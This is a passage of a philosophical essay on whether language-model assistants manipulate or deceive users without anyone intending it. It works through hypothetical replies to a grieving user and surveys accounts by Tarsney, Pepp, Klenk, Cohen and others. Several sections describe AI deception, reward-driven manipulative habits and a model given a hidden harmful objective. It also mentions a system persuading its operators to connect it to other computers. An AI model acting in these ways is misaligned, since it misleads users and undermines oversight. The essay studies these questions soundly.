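People tolerate much mild deception from one another. A lawyer claims to be confident that the jury will find the client innocent, and a teacher tells a struggling pupil that she is sure he can master the material, whatever they privately think. A friend might likewise promise Maya that she will be over her ex by summer. Tarsney thinks this is manageable among humans because listeners expect such talk and discount it, and because no human is clever enough, compared with others, to gain a great advantage from subtle deception.

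Neither condition clearly holds for AI. A system can tailor messages to millions of people at once, and a sufficiently capable one may learn to mislead without saying anything that would count as dishonest in a person. People may also come to rely on it without thinking. Tarsney says he trusts navigation apps so blindly that they could easily steer him past particular billboards. He adds, following Owain Evans and colleagues, that strict rules may be more workable for machines than for people. AI systems might be able to follow them consistently, it would be easier to check whether they do, and protecting an AI system's right to lie may matter less than protecting a person's.

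An assistant that told Maya she would be over her ex by the summer could thus breach a standard that her friend does not have to meet. One argument for this difference is that Maya has known her friend for years and can tell when her friend is just being nice, but she has had less practice discounting a machine's reassurance.

Tarsney proposes two safeguards. The first is a defensive system, a separate AI that checks other systems' statements and adds missing context. It might add a note beneath reply C that many people in Maya's position overestimate the chance of a reunion, with figures if any exist. It could also flag models that regularly mislead people. The system would itself have to be factually reliable. Tarsney prefers this to banning misleading content, and calls his approach "minimal paternalism" because users still see the original statement and judge for themselves.

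*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar. In the study, 488 people sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, an interface pointed out manipulative tactics in the replies, explained them and named the incentives they might serve. People who saw these warnings shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the model's objective than people who didn't. The result is encouraging, but the researchers gave the model its objective, so the study doesn't show that a checker could catch habits that nobody planned. The warnings also made people see the AI as less reliable and less well-intentioned. That distrust was reasonable with this model, but it could do harm if it came from a false alarm under reply A.

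The second safeguard, which Tarsney calls extreme transparency, would attach a record to AI-generated content showing the exact model variant that produced it, the prompt, and the full unedited output. The prompt would show whether an operator had asked for an affectionate companion, but it wouldn't explain a plea to stay that came from training. For unplanned influence, the model's name is more useful because researchers could collect many farewells from the same system and check whether it regularly asks people to stay.

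### Mud, strangers and honest mistakes

Many philosophers would object that the effect view counts far too many things as manipulation. Suppose Jane comes to a fork in a hill path, mistakes a streak of mud on a rock for a painted arrow, and walks the wrong way for two hours. Or suppose Daniel, who is recently divorced, meets a stranger on a train who knows nothing about his life. She tells him truthfully how happy she has been since she remarried her first husband. Full of hope, he sends his ex-wife a message that he would not have endorsed after a night's sleep.

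Jane has a false belief and Daniel has an unwarranted hope, and neither is in their interest. Hardly anyone would say that the mud manipulated Jane or that the stranger manipulated Daniel, but both would be true if manipulation were nothing more than an effect of this kind.

Tarsney's definition applies only to language-generating AI, so it doesn't cover the mud or the stranger. Accidents are also less of a problem for it, because it depends on what a statement *tends* to do. But suppose an assistant told Daniel the stranger's story, with no more design than she had. If such stories tend to make people like Daniel hope, the assistant manipulated him on Tarsney's account. Adding a condition about why the influence exists would exclude the mud and the stranger, but the view would then no longer be about effects alone.

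Honest mistakes raise the same problem. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, imagines that Mary's phone shows the wrong date. John mocks her for thinking it is Tuesday, but believes her once she shows him the phone. She has moved him away from the belief he would have endorsed, so she would be a deceiver if Tarsney's definition of a deceptive statement were extended to people. Thormann also imagines a language model that has learned from internet forums the false claim that there is a seahorse emoji. It repeats the claim to a user and cites one of the forums. If the model has anything like beliefs, its answer agrees with them, but the answer is still deceptive by Tarsney's test. Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements by AI, not strategic deception, which is Thormann's subject.

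A defender of the effect view can accept these results. Tarsney says he is willing to broaden "deception" and "manipulation" to include behaviour that nobody would ordinarily describe that way in a human. He wants a standard for AI systems to meet, and a system can fail it without being blameworthy, as a drug can fail a safety trial. A system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous, he writes, "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Nobody would inspect every remark made on trains, because a stranger's story reaches only one person, Daniel. An assistant may tell the same story to thousands of recently divorced people in a night, and its developer can find out how it affects them. The EU's AI Act similarly covers certain practices because of their effects as well as their aims.

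This reply works well as long as the aim is to protect users. It is less convincing as an account of what manipulation is, because the effect view also excludes cases that most people would call manipulation. When Irving uses a guilt trip to stop Tonya going back to her abusive partner, he moves her towards the choice she would endorse on reflection, so on Tarsney's account he hasn't manipulated her, although many people would say he has.

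Other definitions of AI deception also focus on effects but are narrower. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, draws on research into animal signalling and describes deception as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system. This definition would exclude the mud, but it is unclear what could benefit a language model. One might say that reply C benefits the assistant if similar replies earned a high reward in training, but it would be strange to call this a benefit if training has finished and the reply earns no reward.

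Thormann thinks that definitions of this kind are also a poor guide to risk. A system that flatters everyone by reflex may mislead many people, but it can't adjust to someone who sees through flattery. A system that tracks what its listener believes, and chooses its words to create a false belief, can adjust, so it is more likely to succeed. Thormann reserves the term "strategic deception" for the second case. If reply C is only a reflex, it isn't strategic deception, though Maya would be just as misled. Thormann's distinction is more useful for predicting what the assistant might do next, with someone less trusting or with more at stake.

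Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the gap between outcome and cause with a program that flips two coins. The first coin decides whether the program says it will trade on inside information, and the second decides whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program says that it will trade and that it won't admit it. Someone who saw only that output would call the program deceitful, although the program did not select the concealment for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov accepts that broad behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks but finds them too coarse to explain why a model misled someone.

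A developer who wants to fix Maya's assistant needs that explanation. If the assistant gives reply C because its training texts overstate how often couples reunite, more accurate texts may fix the problem. If it gives reply C because hopeful users clicked to approve such replies, the developer will have to change what is rewarded in training. Reply C raises Maya's estimate from 30% to 60% in both cases.

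## The view that manipulation depends on why the behaviour exists

On the explanation view, finding out why the assistant gives reply C helps its developer fix it and also helps to decide whether the reply is manipulation. The reply is manipulation if its false hope spread because people like Maya approved of it, even if nobody at the company wanted to mislead her. If the assistant picked up the false hope from training texts, it is only repeating a mistake.

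Like the intention view, this view excludes accidental influence, but it doesn't require anyone to have had a motive. Its defenders therefore have to say what can explain an influence when nobody had a motive, and which explanations make the influence manipulative.

### The condition proposed by Pepp and colleagues

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, illustrates the idea with two cases. In the first, Alice spends an evening on a social network, looking at photographs of her friends at parties, and feels more and more dissatisfied with staying in. The network then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys some. In the second, her friend Brandon happens to message her at the same moment to invite her to the concert, and she accepts. She is equally anxious in both cases and may decide equally badly. But Brandon would have sent his message whatever mood she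 was in, whereas the network's algorithm showed her the advertisement because it had learnt that people like Alice click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs.

In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) build this difference into their account of manipulation. They propose that a behaviour with a certain influence on someone is manipulation only if its tendency to have that influence, on that person or on relevantly similar ones, partly explains why it occurs. The condition applies to people, animals, institutions and machines. Neither the mud that misled Jane nor the story that misled Daniel meets it, since neither was there because of its effect on people like them.

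The clause about similar people matters for AI because Maya's assistant developed its tendencies before she used it. Any explanation of this kind for reply B would have to come from how earlier users or raters reacted to similar replies. "Only if" means that meeting this condition isn't enough, and the influence must also be objectionable. In a summary for Cardiff University, Pepp and colleagues describe objectionable influence as the kind that tends to bypass people's rational decision-making.

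Their own example is a hypothetical Instagram algorithm. An engineer wants it to suggest videos that people will find interesting, and measures interest by how long they watch. After some training, the algorithm shows users of all political views far-right videos urging insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others are appalled, but both groups keep watching. The engineer did not foresee any of this. Still, the algorithm shows these videos partly because they keep people watching for longer than those people would rationally have chosen.

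Pepp and colleagues consider three ways to make sense of the claim that such a machine manipulates people. The first is to argue that our existing concept of manipulation covers machines. The second is to treat the claim as loose talk and hold that, strictly speaking, only the people behind the machine can manipulate anyone. The third, which they tentatively favour, is to change the concept so that it serves us better. Their reasons are practical. Such algorithms threaten people's autonomy and well-being, and we want to know who is responsible and how to prevent the harm. With the revised concept, we can expect the company to take precautions without first finding an engineer to blame.

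Pepp and colleagues are revising the concept of manipulation, so the fact that people don't ordinarily use the word this way is no objection to their view. A revised concept has to be judged by whether it covers the influences we have reason to prevent and excludes the others.

### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk's account also depends on why an influence exists, but it focuses on what the explanation lacks, which is concern for whether the influence reveals reasons. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. Roughly, the manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had shown the person no reason at all. The manipulator need not think this consciously.

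A manipulator disregards whether the method shows people their reasons, but need not disregard the reasons themselves. A car salesman who sincerely believes that a customer has good reason to buy the car still manipulates her if he picks whichever pitch sells best. Klenk says the same of parents who know that a small child has good reason to go to bed but use whatever method gets the child there.

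Even sound arguments can be manipulative on this account. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, discusses the philosopher Moti Gorin's case of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she expects arguments to win the election, and who would drop them if something else worked better. Klenk compares manipulation to what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech by someone who, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether it is true.

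The 2021 definition refers to what a manipulator aims at and disregards, so it seems to require that the manipulator have a mind. Klenk later reads the definition in terms of function. The function of a thing is, roughly, whatever it does that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Some websites make it tiresome to cancel a subscription. According to Klenk, the function of this design is to lock customers in, which can be true even if no individual at the company intended it. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), Klenk adds that animals, automated systems and even simple artefacts can have goals in this functional sense.

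On this reading, whether an influence is manipulative depends on whether it has the function of affecting someone, and whether the means used function partly to reveal reasons to that person. A "watch next" button affects what people watch, but the videos it shows aren't selected for giving people reasons to watch them. In 2024 Klenk treated language models optimised to influence their users as a possibility for the future. Training on user feedback already comes close to such optimisation, because approval is one of the effects a reply has on a user.

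On this reading, the program that tests farewell messages and keeps the most effective one manipulates people, whether or not anybody at the company was reckless. As expected, the reading also implies that Irving manipulated Tonya if he chose a guilt trip because it would work, even though she was better off.

Klenk explains being manipulated in a similar way. In Klenk's version of *Othello*, Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief is then true, but he could still complain about how he came to hold it. If he had come to suspect her because of a bad dream, his belief would be unfortunate but not the result of manipulation. Maya could make the same complaint as Othello if her ex did come back. Her hope would have been correct, but she would have got it from a system that gave her hope because hope was popular.

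As on Noggle's view, wording alone doesn't determine whether a statement is manipulative. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which may be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

### How reply B could spread without anyone choosing it

Training can produce the kind of explanation that Pepp and colleagues have in mind, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that when people mention going to bed, an assistant gives reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10% of the time. Users approve of reply A in 60% of cases and reply B in 66%. Each round of training then makes a reply more common in proportion to its approval rate.

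Each round then multiplies the odds of reply B by 66/60, or 1.1. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after *n* rounds they are

1.1ⁿ / 9.

Reply B makes up 10.9% of replies after one round, a change nobody would notice, and 22% after ten. It passes half in round 24, reaching 52%, and makes up 93% after 50 rounds. A smaller advantage has the same result but takes longer. If users approved of reply B in only 61% of cases, it would pass half in round 133.

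Biologists use nearly the same calculation to model how a type of animal spreads in a population. In the replicator equation, the change in a type's share equals its current share multiplied by the difference between its payoff and the average payoff. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) derives this equation for a population whose members copy one another's successful choices, and relates it to a simple reinforcement learning rule. In the first round of the illustration, average approval is 60.6%, so reply B is 5.4 points above average and its share grows. The illustration also divides by the average, which affects how fast the shares change but not in which direction.

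In real training, a model can give countless replies, feedback is noisy, and other reward signals may count against a plea to stay. But the illustration shows how reply B could become the assistant's usual farewell without anyone choosing it or even reading it. The reply would be common because of how people reacted to it, so its use would hardly be an accident.

### Comfort or difficulty in leaving

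The calculation is the same whatever the reason for reply B's extra six points. People may have felt cared for. They may instead have found it hard to leave, stayed for another half hour, and had more chances to click thumbs-up. Or the plea may have contributed nothing, and people may have approved of replies containing "I'll miss you" because those replies also referred to what they had said earlier.

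*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this last possibility with a simple simulation of a policy that chooses among 16 possible actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality but played no part in the reward. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, which shows that a trait can spread because it is correlated with what is rewarded.

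The explanation view treats these possibilities differently. If reply B spread because people found it hard to leave, it meets the condition Pepp and colleagues propose. If the plea spread only because it accompanied something people liked, its hold on them doesn't explain why it spread, so the explanation view doesn't count it as manipulation, even if it keeps Maya up until three.

Graff thinks that Pepp and colleagues are moving in the right direction but objects that it is often impossible to say what explains the output of a neural network. That is a fair worry about a single sentence. It is less serious for a habit, because a developer can vary the replies and see which part of them earns the approval. For example, the developer could write a warm farewell without a plea ("I'm glad we talked, sleep well") and a plea without any added warmth ("Don't go yet"). People who say they are going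 to bed would then receive one of four replies at random. With the invented figures from above, the two main explanations predict different results:

| Reply | Approval if comfort earned the extra points | Approval if difficulty in leaving earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 60% | 60% |
| Added warmth, no plea | 66% | 60% |
| Plea, no added warmth | 60% | 66% |
| Reply B, with both | 66% | 66% |

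The results might well fall between the two columns. A plea may work only on someone whom the assistant has already made to feel wanted. Difficulty in leaving would still be part of the explanation, which is all that Pepp and colleagues require. The developer should also record how long people stay and ask them the next morning whether they were glad of the reply. Testing this on unsuspecting people at 1 a.m. would be objectionable, so participants would have to agree in advance, although knowing about the test might make the plea less effective.

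The comparison shows what earns approval now, but the condition is about what earned it during training, which may be different. If the approval came from paid raters reading transcripts, none of whom was lonely or trying to get to bed, the plea can't have spread by making it hard for them to leave. They may have just found it touching. To test the explanation more directly, the developer could repeat the training and count only approval that people gave the next morning. If reply B no longer spread but the warm farewell did, the plea had probably spread because of its effect on people in the moment.

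### Good comfort spreads because it comforts

The hardest problem for the explanation view is reply A. Suppose an assistant often gives it because people who receive it feel calmer and click thumbs-up. Its tendency to change how people feel then explains why it occurs, just as with reply B. The same is true of much human kindness. Someone who has sat with several grieving friends speaks softly because they have learnt that it soothes people, and a parent hums because it settles the baby. Very little of this kindness works by giving people reasons. If it all counts as manipulation, the explanation view no longer draws the distinction between support and manipulation that it was meant to draw.

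Klenk's account is especially vulnerable here. Of the four replies, reply D, with its advice on sleep, does the most to show Maya reasons, while reply A, a warm good night, shows her fewer. Klenk doesn't claim that avoiding manipulation is all that matters, so he can say that reply D is bad in some other way. But it would be strange if reply A were more manipulative than reply D.

He is aware that his account may cover too much. In 2021 he suggested that most AI systems might be unable to avoid manipulating people, since a machine that can't grasp causes can hardly aim to reveal reasons. By 2024 he saw a risk that all generative AI could count as manipulative on his account, which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. The functional reading helps with this part of the problem. A smoke alarm understands nothing, but its function is to give people a reason to leave the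 building. A language model's replies could have a similar function if its training favoured replies that give people good reasons.

One could accept that comfort is manipulative but deny that this makes it wrong. Klenk argued in 2021 that we shouldn't build disapproval into the concept, and suspected that manipulation is often permissible, as it is with young children. By 2024, however, he was calling manipulation morally dubious and suggesting that it may be wrong unless something outweighs it. It is hard to believe that humming to a baby is even slightly wrong. We can fairly call ordinary comfort manipulative only if the word doesn't imply wrongdoing, but then we need a further theory to explain why reply B is worse than reply A.

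Another answer is that comfort reveals more reasons than it seems to. Klenk points out that people often have good reasons for feelings they don't reflect on, and that an influence can reveal such reasons without making anyone deliberate. Saying "Of course you feel lost" shows Maya that her grief fits what has happened to her. Suggesting that she ring her sister reminds her that someone would want to hear from her. A friend who sits beside her in silence shows her that she isn't alone. An AI system can do the first two as well as a friend can. But "I'll miss you" gives her a reason to stay only if it is true.

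On this answer, much comfort doesn't count as manipulation, but the functional reading also requires that the assistant give a reply partly because it reveals a reason. If people would have clicked thumbs-up just as readily for a groundless reassurance, the assistant is like Gorin's politician, whose arguments are sound only because sound arguments happen to win votes. If graders also mark down reassurance that is false or beside the point, the comforting replies that survive are common partly because they are apt. Klenk's account would be more plausible if this were enough, and revealing reasons didn't have to be the main purpose of every kind word.

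### Adding a condition on the quality of the influence

Pepp and colleagues could answer differently. They hold that an influence is manipulative only if its effect explains why it exists and it is also of a bad kind. This answer depends on what makes an influence bad, and their suggestion, that it bypasses rational decision-making, doesn't separate reply A from reply B. Klenk objects that people accept most of what others tell them without deliberating, and nobody calls that manipulation. A kind word at 1 a.m. doesn't work through deliberation either. Klenk adds that charm and peer pressure can be manipulative without bypassing reason.

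It seems better to borrow the second condition from the effect view. An influence would then be manipulative if it tends to move people away from what they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and if it occurs partly because it has that effect. Reply A is not manipulative, since few people would regret a good night's sleep and a call to a sister. Reply B is manipulative if people stay up when they would have endorsed going to bed, and if the reply became common because they stayed.

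A reward for long conversations favours replies that keep people talking, whether or not they regret it later. So, strictly speaking, reply B spread because it kept people talking, not because it kept them talking against their better judgement. A defender of the combined view should say that the first explanation is enough for the influence to count as manipulation, provided the influence is in fact bad. Otherwise an indifferent process could never manipulate anyone, and such processes were the reason for dropping the requirement of intention.

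The combined view is harder to apply than the effect view. Both require someone to judge what a grieving person would endorse, which is already difficult, and the combined view also requires them to reconstruct what happened in training. Like the effect view, it doesn't count Irving's guilt trip as manipulation, so people who are sure that he manipulated Tonya will find Klenk's account closer to the truth. Someone who mainly wants to protect users may accept this exclusion.

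Klenk's idea of indifference can still be useful when applied to whole systems. A friend who comforts Maya would stop if she noticed that their talks were keeping Maya up every night. A system whose training rewarded only approval has no such limit. It may say good night to her this week because that is popular, and ask her to stay next week because another round of training has found that more popular. Reply A does Maya no harm, whatever the assistant's reason for giving it. But knowing the reason helps to predict what the assistant will do when comforting Maya is no longer in her interests, and no one can learn that from her reaction to reply A.

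### How far back the explanation may go

Pepp and colleagues' condition and Klenk's account both leave open which part of a model's history counts. A model learns from human writing before any training that rewards approval. People have written pleading farewells for centuries, partly because such pleas work on their readers. So "I'll miss you" appears in the training data, and the assistant uses it, partly because of its effect on readers. By this reasoning, almost every emotional phrase would meet the condition, including those in letters of condolence.

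A defender of this view could count only the training that the developer carried out to shape the assistant's replies. This makes sense if the concept of manipulation is meant to help companies decide what to check. But then a developer whose training data included thousands of manipulative letters, and who never looked for their influence, could not be accused of manipulation, while one that accidentally rewarded the same phrases could be.

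It is also unclear how to describe the behaviour that needs explaining. The assistant may never have written reply B word for word before it wrote to Maya. Training strengthened some broader habit. If that habit was warmth, strengthened because it comforted people, reply B is an unfortunate side effect of something good. If the habit was prolonging goodbyes, reply B is a typical instance of it. Experiments can show how the assistant's farewells vary with what training rewarded, but they may not show which description is right.

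Even where there is a clear answer, Maya can't find it. Two companies might sell her assistants that send the same farewell and make her lose the same amount of sleep, but only one might be manipulating her, and the difference would lie in training records she will never see. Graff thinks a company shouldn't escape blame just because nobody can explain how its algorithm works, and proposes a test that doesn't require an explanation. Under this test, online influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. Graff compares this to exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong even if nobody can show who will fall ill or whether asbestos was the cause. If a company could have foreseen that its assistant's farewells would keep lonely people from leaving when they meant to, it would fail this test regardless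 of why the farewells became common. Graff leaves open whether such influence should be called manipulation at all.

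## The view that the concept of manipulation cannot settle the matter

A court could apply Graff's test to reply B without deciding whether the reply was manipulation. Sceptics about the concept think most of the important questions can also be answered without deciding what counts as manipulation. Some believe the word has no sharp definition. Others think it doesn't matter whether it has one, because what is wrong with an influence, or what to do about it, doesn't depend on the word.

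### Features without a boundary

In 1995 Felicia Ackerman argued that the term "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she linked it to deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and several other features, and held that none of them is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Philosophers often compare such concepts to that of a game. Patience has no opponent and catch has no winner, but both are called games because they resemble enough other games.

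Shlomo Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, tests existing definitions against cases. In one, a couple are discussing whether to go camping when the parent in favour calls out to ask the children who wants to go. They cheer, and the other parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. Cohen thinks this is clearly manipulation, but the parent who gives in makes no mistake, which counts against Noggle's single definition. In another case, a man in a bad mood falsely tells a passer-by that he has no idea whether the street leads to the market, because he doesn't want a conversation. Cohen wouldn't call this manipulation, even though it causes a false belief, because the man takes no interest in how the passer-by's mind works and has no use for him.

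Cohen concludes that people need some practical grasp of manipulation before any definition can help them. On his account, they recognise it as an influence that seems to operate a person like a machine, which he calls "mechanification". Whether the metaphor fits depends on a cluster of features, and Cohen (2025) lists ten in *Manipulation*. The more of them an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation.

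The table below applies the ten features to the four replies Maya might receive, assuming nobody planned any of them. "Depends" means that the answer depends on what the company gains from the reply and how it uses that gain.

| Feature | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to influence her in this way | none known | none known | none known | none known |
| Intensity of that intention | none known | none known | none known | none known |
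| Getting into her head | slightly | yes | yes | no |
| Exploiting a psychological vulnerability | no | yes | yes | no |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | slightly | yes | yes | no |
| Lack of transparency | no | slightly | yes | no |
| Unwanted effect on her | no | yes | yes | slightly |
| Done for the influencer's sake | no | depends | depends | depends |
| Making her a pawn in a larger plan | no | depends | depends | no |
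| More influence than she would expect in the situation | no | yes | yes | no |

Reply C comes closest to a typical case of manipulation, followed closely by reply B. Four of the ten features concern the influencer's aims or plans, so an unplanned reply can hardly be a perfect example, but on Cohen's account it can still be manipulation. The totals don't decide which replies are manipulative, because Cohen leaves it to perception which combinations of features qualify. Two people who agree on every entry in the table could therefore still disagree about reply B.

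Reply B is fairly transparent, since anyone can see that "I'll miss you" is a plea to stay, but that may not protect Maya. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a mother who asks her daughter how she can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter knows exactly what her mother is doing, and it works anyway. Smith, Eslami and colleagues found that warnings about manipulative tactics protected people's beliefs, but someone can still feel guilty without believing anything false.

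### Harmless manipulation

The features that reply A has to a slight degree are very common in ordinary life. Cohen describes a morning when a parent sets the alarm clock ten minutes fast, then tells a small daughter who won't take off her pyjamas that dressing quickly will prove she is a grown-up. He counts both as manipulation, and nobody would complain about either.

Cohen (2026), in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, uses such cases to argue that no feature that makes actions wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. If so, some manipulation isn't wrong to any degree. Cohen also denies that manipulation is always bad in the way pain is, which something can be without being wrong. He calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and get past their insecurities where rational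 persuasion would fail or make things worse, and he thinks something so necessary to a good life can't be bad at its core.

On this view, Maya's assistant does nothing wrong by soothing her at 1 a.m. without arguing with her, even if someone calls that manipulation. But a developer then learns very little from the word. Most people use it at least partly to criticise, and anyone who adopts Cohen's broader use needs another reason to criticise reply B, such as its effect on her sleep.

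Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the criticism has little to do with autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her argument is that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, so they don't take the choice away. Maya, for example, can close the app at any moment after reply B. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse all manipulation. Her main example is romantic love, because winning someone's love often involves, and may even require, a good deal of behaviour that counts as manipulation. She writes, "No rational chooser can do anything without the aid of nonrational influences" (quoted in Cohen 2017, *Manipulation and Deception*).

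One answer to Buss is that people can keep their power to choose and still become less able to get what they have chosen. If Maya wants company and reply C persuades her that her friends don't understand her, she will choose to avoid the people who could keep her company. This answer doesn't cover reply B, which need not leave her with any false belief that matters. But the comparison with love is weak for reply B, because in courtship two people each try to win the other and either may end up hurt, while the assistant probably has nothing at stake.

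### Which of Maya's rights a reply could infringe

Sophie Gibert defended another account of the wrong, the Reductive View, in 2023. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that manipulation wrongs people only by infringing rights they have anyway. In an abstract reproduced by Soziopolis, she adds that autonomy is relevant only because some of these are rights against interference, which people sometimes call autonomy rights.

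The view suits unplanned influence well, because people can infringe a right by accident. A traveller who takes the wrong suitcase from the carousel infringes its owner's rights without intending to. So if reply C infringes one of Maya's rights, it doesn't matter whether anybody meant it to mislead her. The obvious candidate is a right not to be deceived by those who advise her. Reply C may also wrong her friends, because it disparages them when the system had no information about them.

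Reply A infringes no plausible right. Reply D probably doesn't either, since people have no general right to sympathy from software. But Reply D could infringe a right if the company had sold Maya a companion with the promise that it would comfort her, or if she had said something that suggested she was in danger.

It is harder to say what right reply B infringes. "I'll miss you" may be deceptive, because it claims a feeling the assistant probably doesn't have. But suppose the assistant had written "Stay a little longer, it's only one o'clock" and kept her up just as late. She has a right to leave, but nothing prevents her. A defender of Gibert's view could say that this version does no wrong, or could propose a right against products that work on people's loneliness to keep them using the product. The second answer is more attractive, but it risks inventing a right to fit the case. The Stanford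 Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that we should have independent reason to believe in the rights Gibert relies on.

Gibert's evidence includes cases in which manipulation seems permissible. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to her paper, objects that these cases come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people dispute whether manipulative tactics are acceptable. It also argues that the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. If it is, a developer that found its assistant pleading with people at bedtime would need a good reason to let this continue, even if nobody could name the right that the pleading infringed.

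### Naming the troubling feature

Anne Barnhill, whose 2014 definition belongs to the effect view, later argued that for practical purposes it may not be worth deciding which influences are manipulation. In a chapter of the volume edited by Jongepier and Klenk, she discusses a 2018 American political advertisement that showed a caravan of Central American migrants alongside a Mexican immigrant who had killed two police officers. On Noggle's early account, whether the advertisement was manipulative depends on whether its makers thought the fear it aroused was appropriate; on other accounts, it depends on other facts. Barnhill doubts that philosophers will ever agree on one account. She also sees a danger in applying one, because an influence that people rightly complain about could fall just outside the chosen definition, and then nobody would examine it further.

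She would treat the charge of manipulation as a sign that something may be wrong, and ask what prompted it. The influence might be covert or misleading, play on a weakness, arouse an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or fail to engage people in deliberation when the situation calls for it. One can then ask whether that feature is objectionable between these parties, what effects the influence has when it reaches very many people, and whether preventing it would be justified.

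These questions identify three separate problems with reply B. It claims a feeling, makes leaving seem unkind, and causes Maya to lose sleep. A developer could remove the claim without fixing the other two. Reply A has none of these problems. It doesn't engage Maya in deliberation, but she has already decided to go to bed and has nothing left to deliberate about.

Cass Sunstein takes a similar approach to the law. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) denies that there is a single definition and offers a working one, on which manipulation is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Sunstein proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, and he thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose if it identifies the forms that governments have reason to regulate. These forms include "sludge", deliberately making something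 harder to do so that people give up.

Unlike Cohen, Sunstein is confident that manipulation is wrong. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons. Kantians can object that manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. People who care mainly about welfare can object that it replaces a person's own choice with that of an outsider who probably knows less about her life. The second objection fits reply B even if nobody planned the influence, because Maya knows when she has to get up and how she feels after a short night, and the assistant may know neither.

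### Guidance, manipulation and free will

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make future AI systems with brain-like motivations safe, raises a more basic doubt in his forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He argues that the everyday distinction between guiding people and manipulating them rests on a confused picture of free will.

On this picture, each person contains a self that wants things and starts actions, and nothing causes what the self wants. An action is a person's own if the chain of causes behind it begins with that self. If the chain begins with somebody else's will, that other person has manipulated them. In Byrnes's example, Bob lies to someone about what a button does, and when that person presses it, we feel that Bob was really the one who acted. Byrnes thinks nothing in the world matches this picture, because every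 desire has earlier causes, such as the hormone that makes a hungry person want food. He adds that people tend to call an influence counsel if they approve of it and manipulation if they don't.

Suppose, then, that a developer tells a very capable AI system to respect Maya's free will. The better the system can predict her, the less sense the instruction makes, because it can trace her choices to causes outside her, including its own words. Byrnes considers several substitutes:

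- The system could avoid changing what people want. But even a plain fact can change what someone wants.
- It could be indifferent to what people end up wanting. But Byrnes doubts that a system can explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands, and he thinks beliefs and desires are too entangled for it to care only about the beliefs.
- It could learn from people which conversations they consider good. But a system with aims of its own might gradually change their standards.

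His current guess is that manipulation has no definition robust enough for a powerful system to follow safely.

Byrnes accepts that a confused concept can have a sound replacement. He points out that people's intuitive physics is also confused, yet many of its concepts correspond roughly to rigorous ones. Tarsney's test could be such a replacement, since it relies on what Maya would endorse under semi-ideal conditions and doesn't mention free will. Byrnes finds a close relative of this test worth thinking about, but he has no idea what training would give an AI system the motive to follow it. His argument is therefore stronger as a warning about training than as a case against the distinction between support and manipulation.

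Byrnes declines to comment on language models, but his point about shifting standards applies to them too. If people get used to assistants that ask them to stay, an assistant that just says good night may start to seem cold. Training on user feedback would then favour asking people to stay, and asking users about this behaviour would no longer reveal a problem.

### Turning someone's agency against them

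Massimo Renzo thinks that manipulation involves a distinct wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agrees that manipulated people keep their capacity to respond to reasons, but holds that the manipulator exploits it, so that their own efforts to act well serve the manipulator's ends. Reply B illustrates this, because part of what keeps Maya in the conversation is a good quality, her reluctance to leave someone feeling lonely. Buss would say that Maya still chooses to stay, but on Renzo's account the manipulator is using her ability to choose.

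This also explains why many people feel Irving owed Tonya something better than a guilt trip, even though he was helping her. Renzo says someone who manipulates another person for her own good makes her happiness his goal, but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Gibert would have to find a separate right that Irving infringed.

However, Renzo defines manipulation as intentional. If nobody intended reply B, then nobody exploited Maya's kindness, and his account doesn't explain what was wrong. One could extend it, as Klenk extends his own, by appealing to what the reply is for. The company would then be using her kindness if it rewarded whatever kept people talking, since longer conversations serve its ends. Cohen (2025) would resist even the original account, arguing in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* that manipulation is often a way of showing respect,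 because politeness and the protection of privacy depend on it. For example, a host who sees that a guest dreads a question about her divorce may steer the conversation elsewhere without telling anyone why.

### Tactics that nobody has listed

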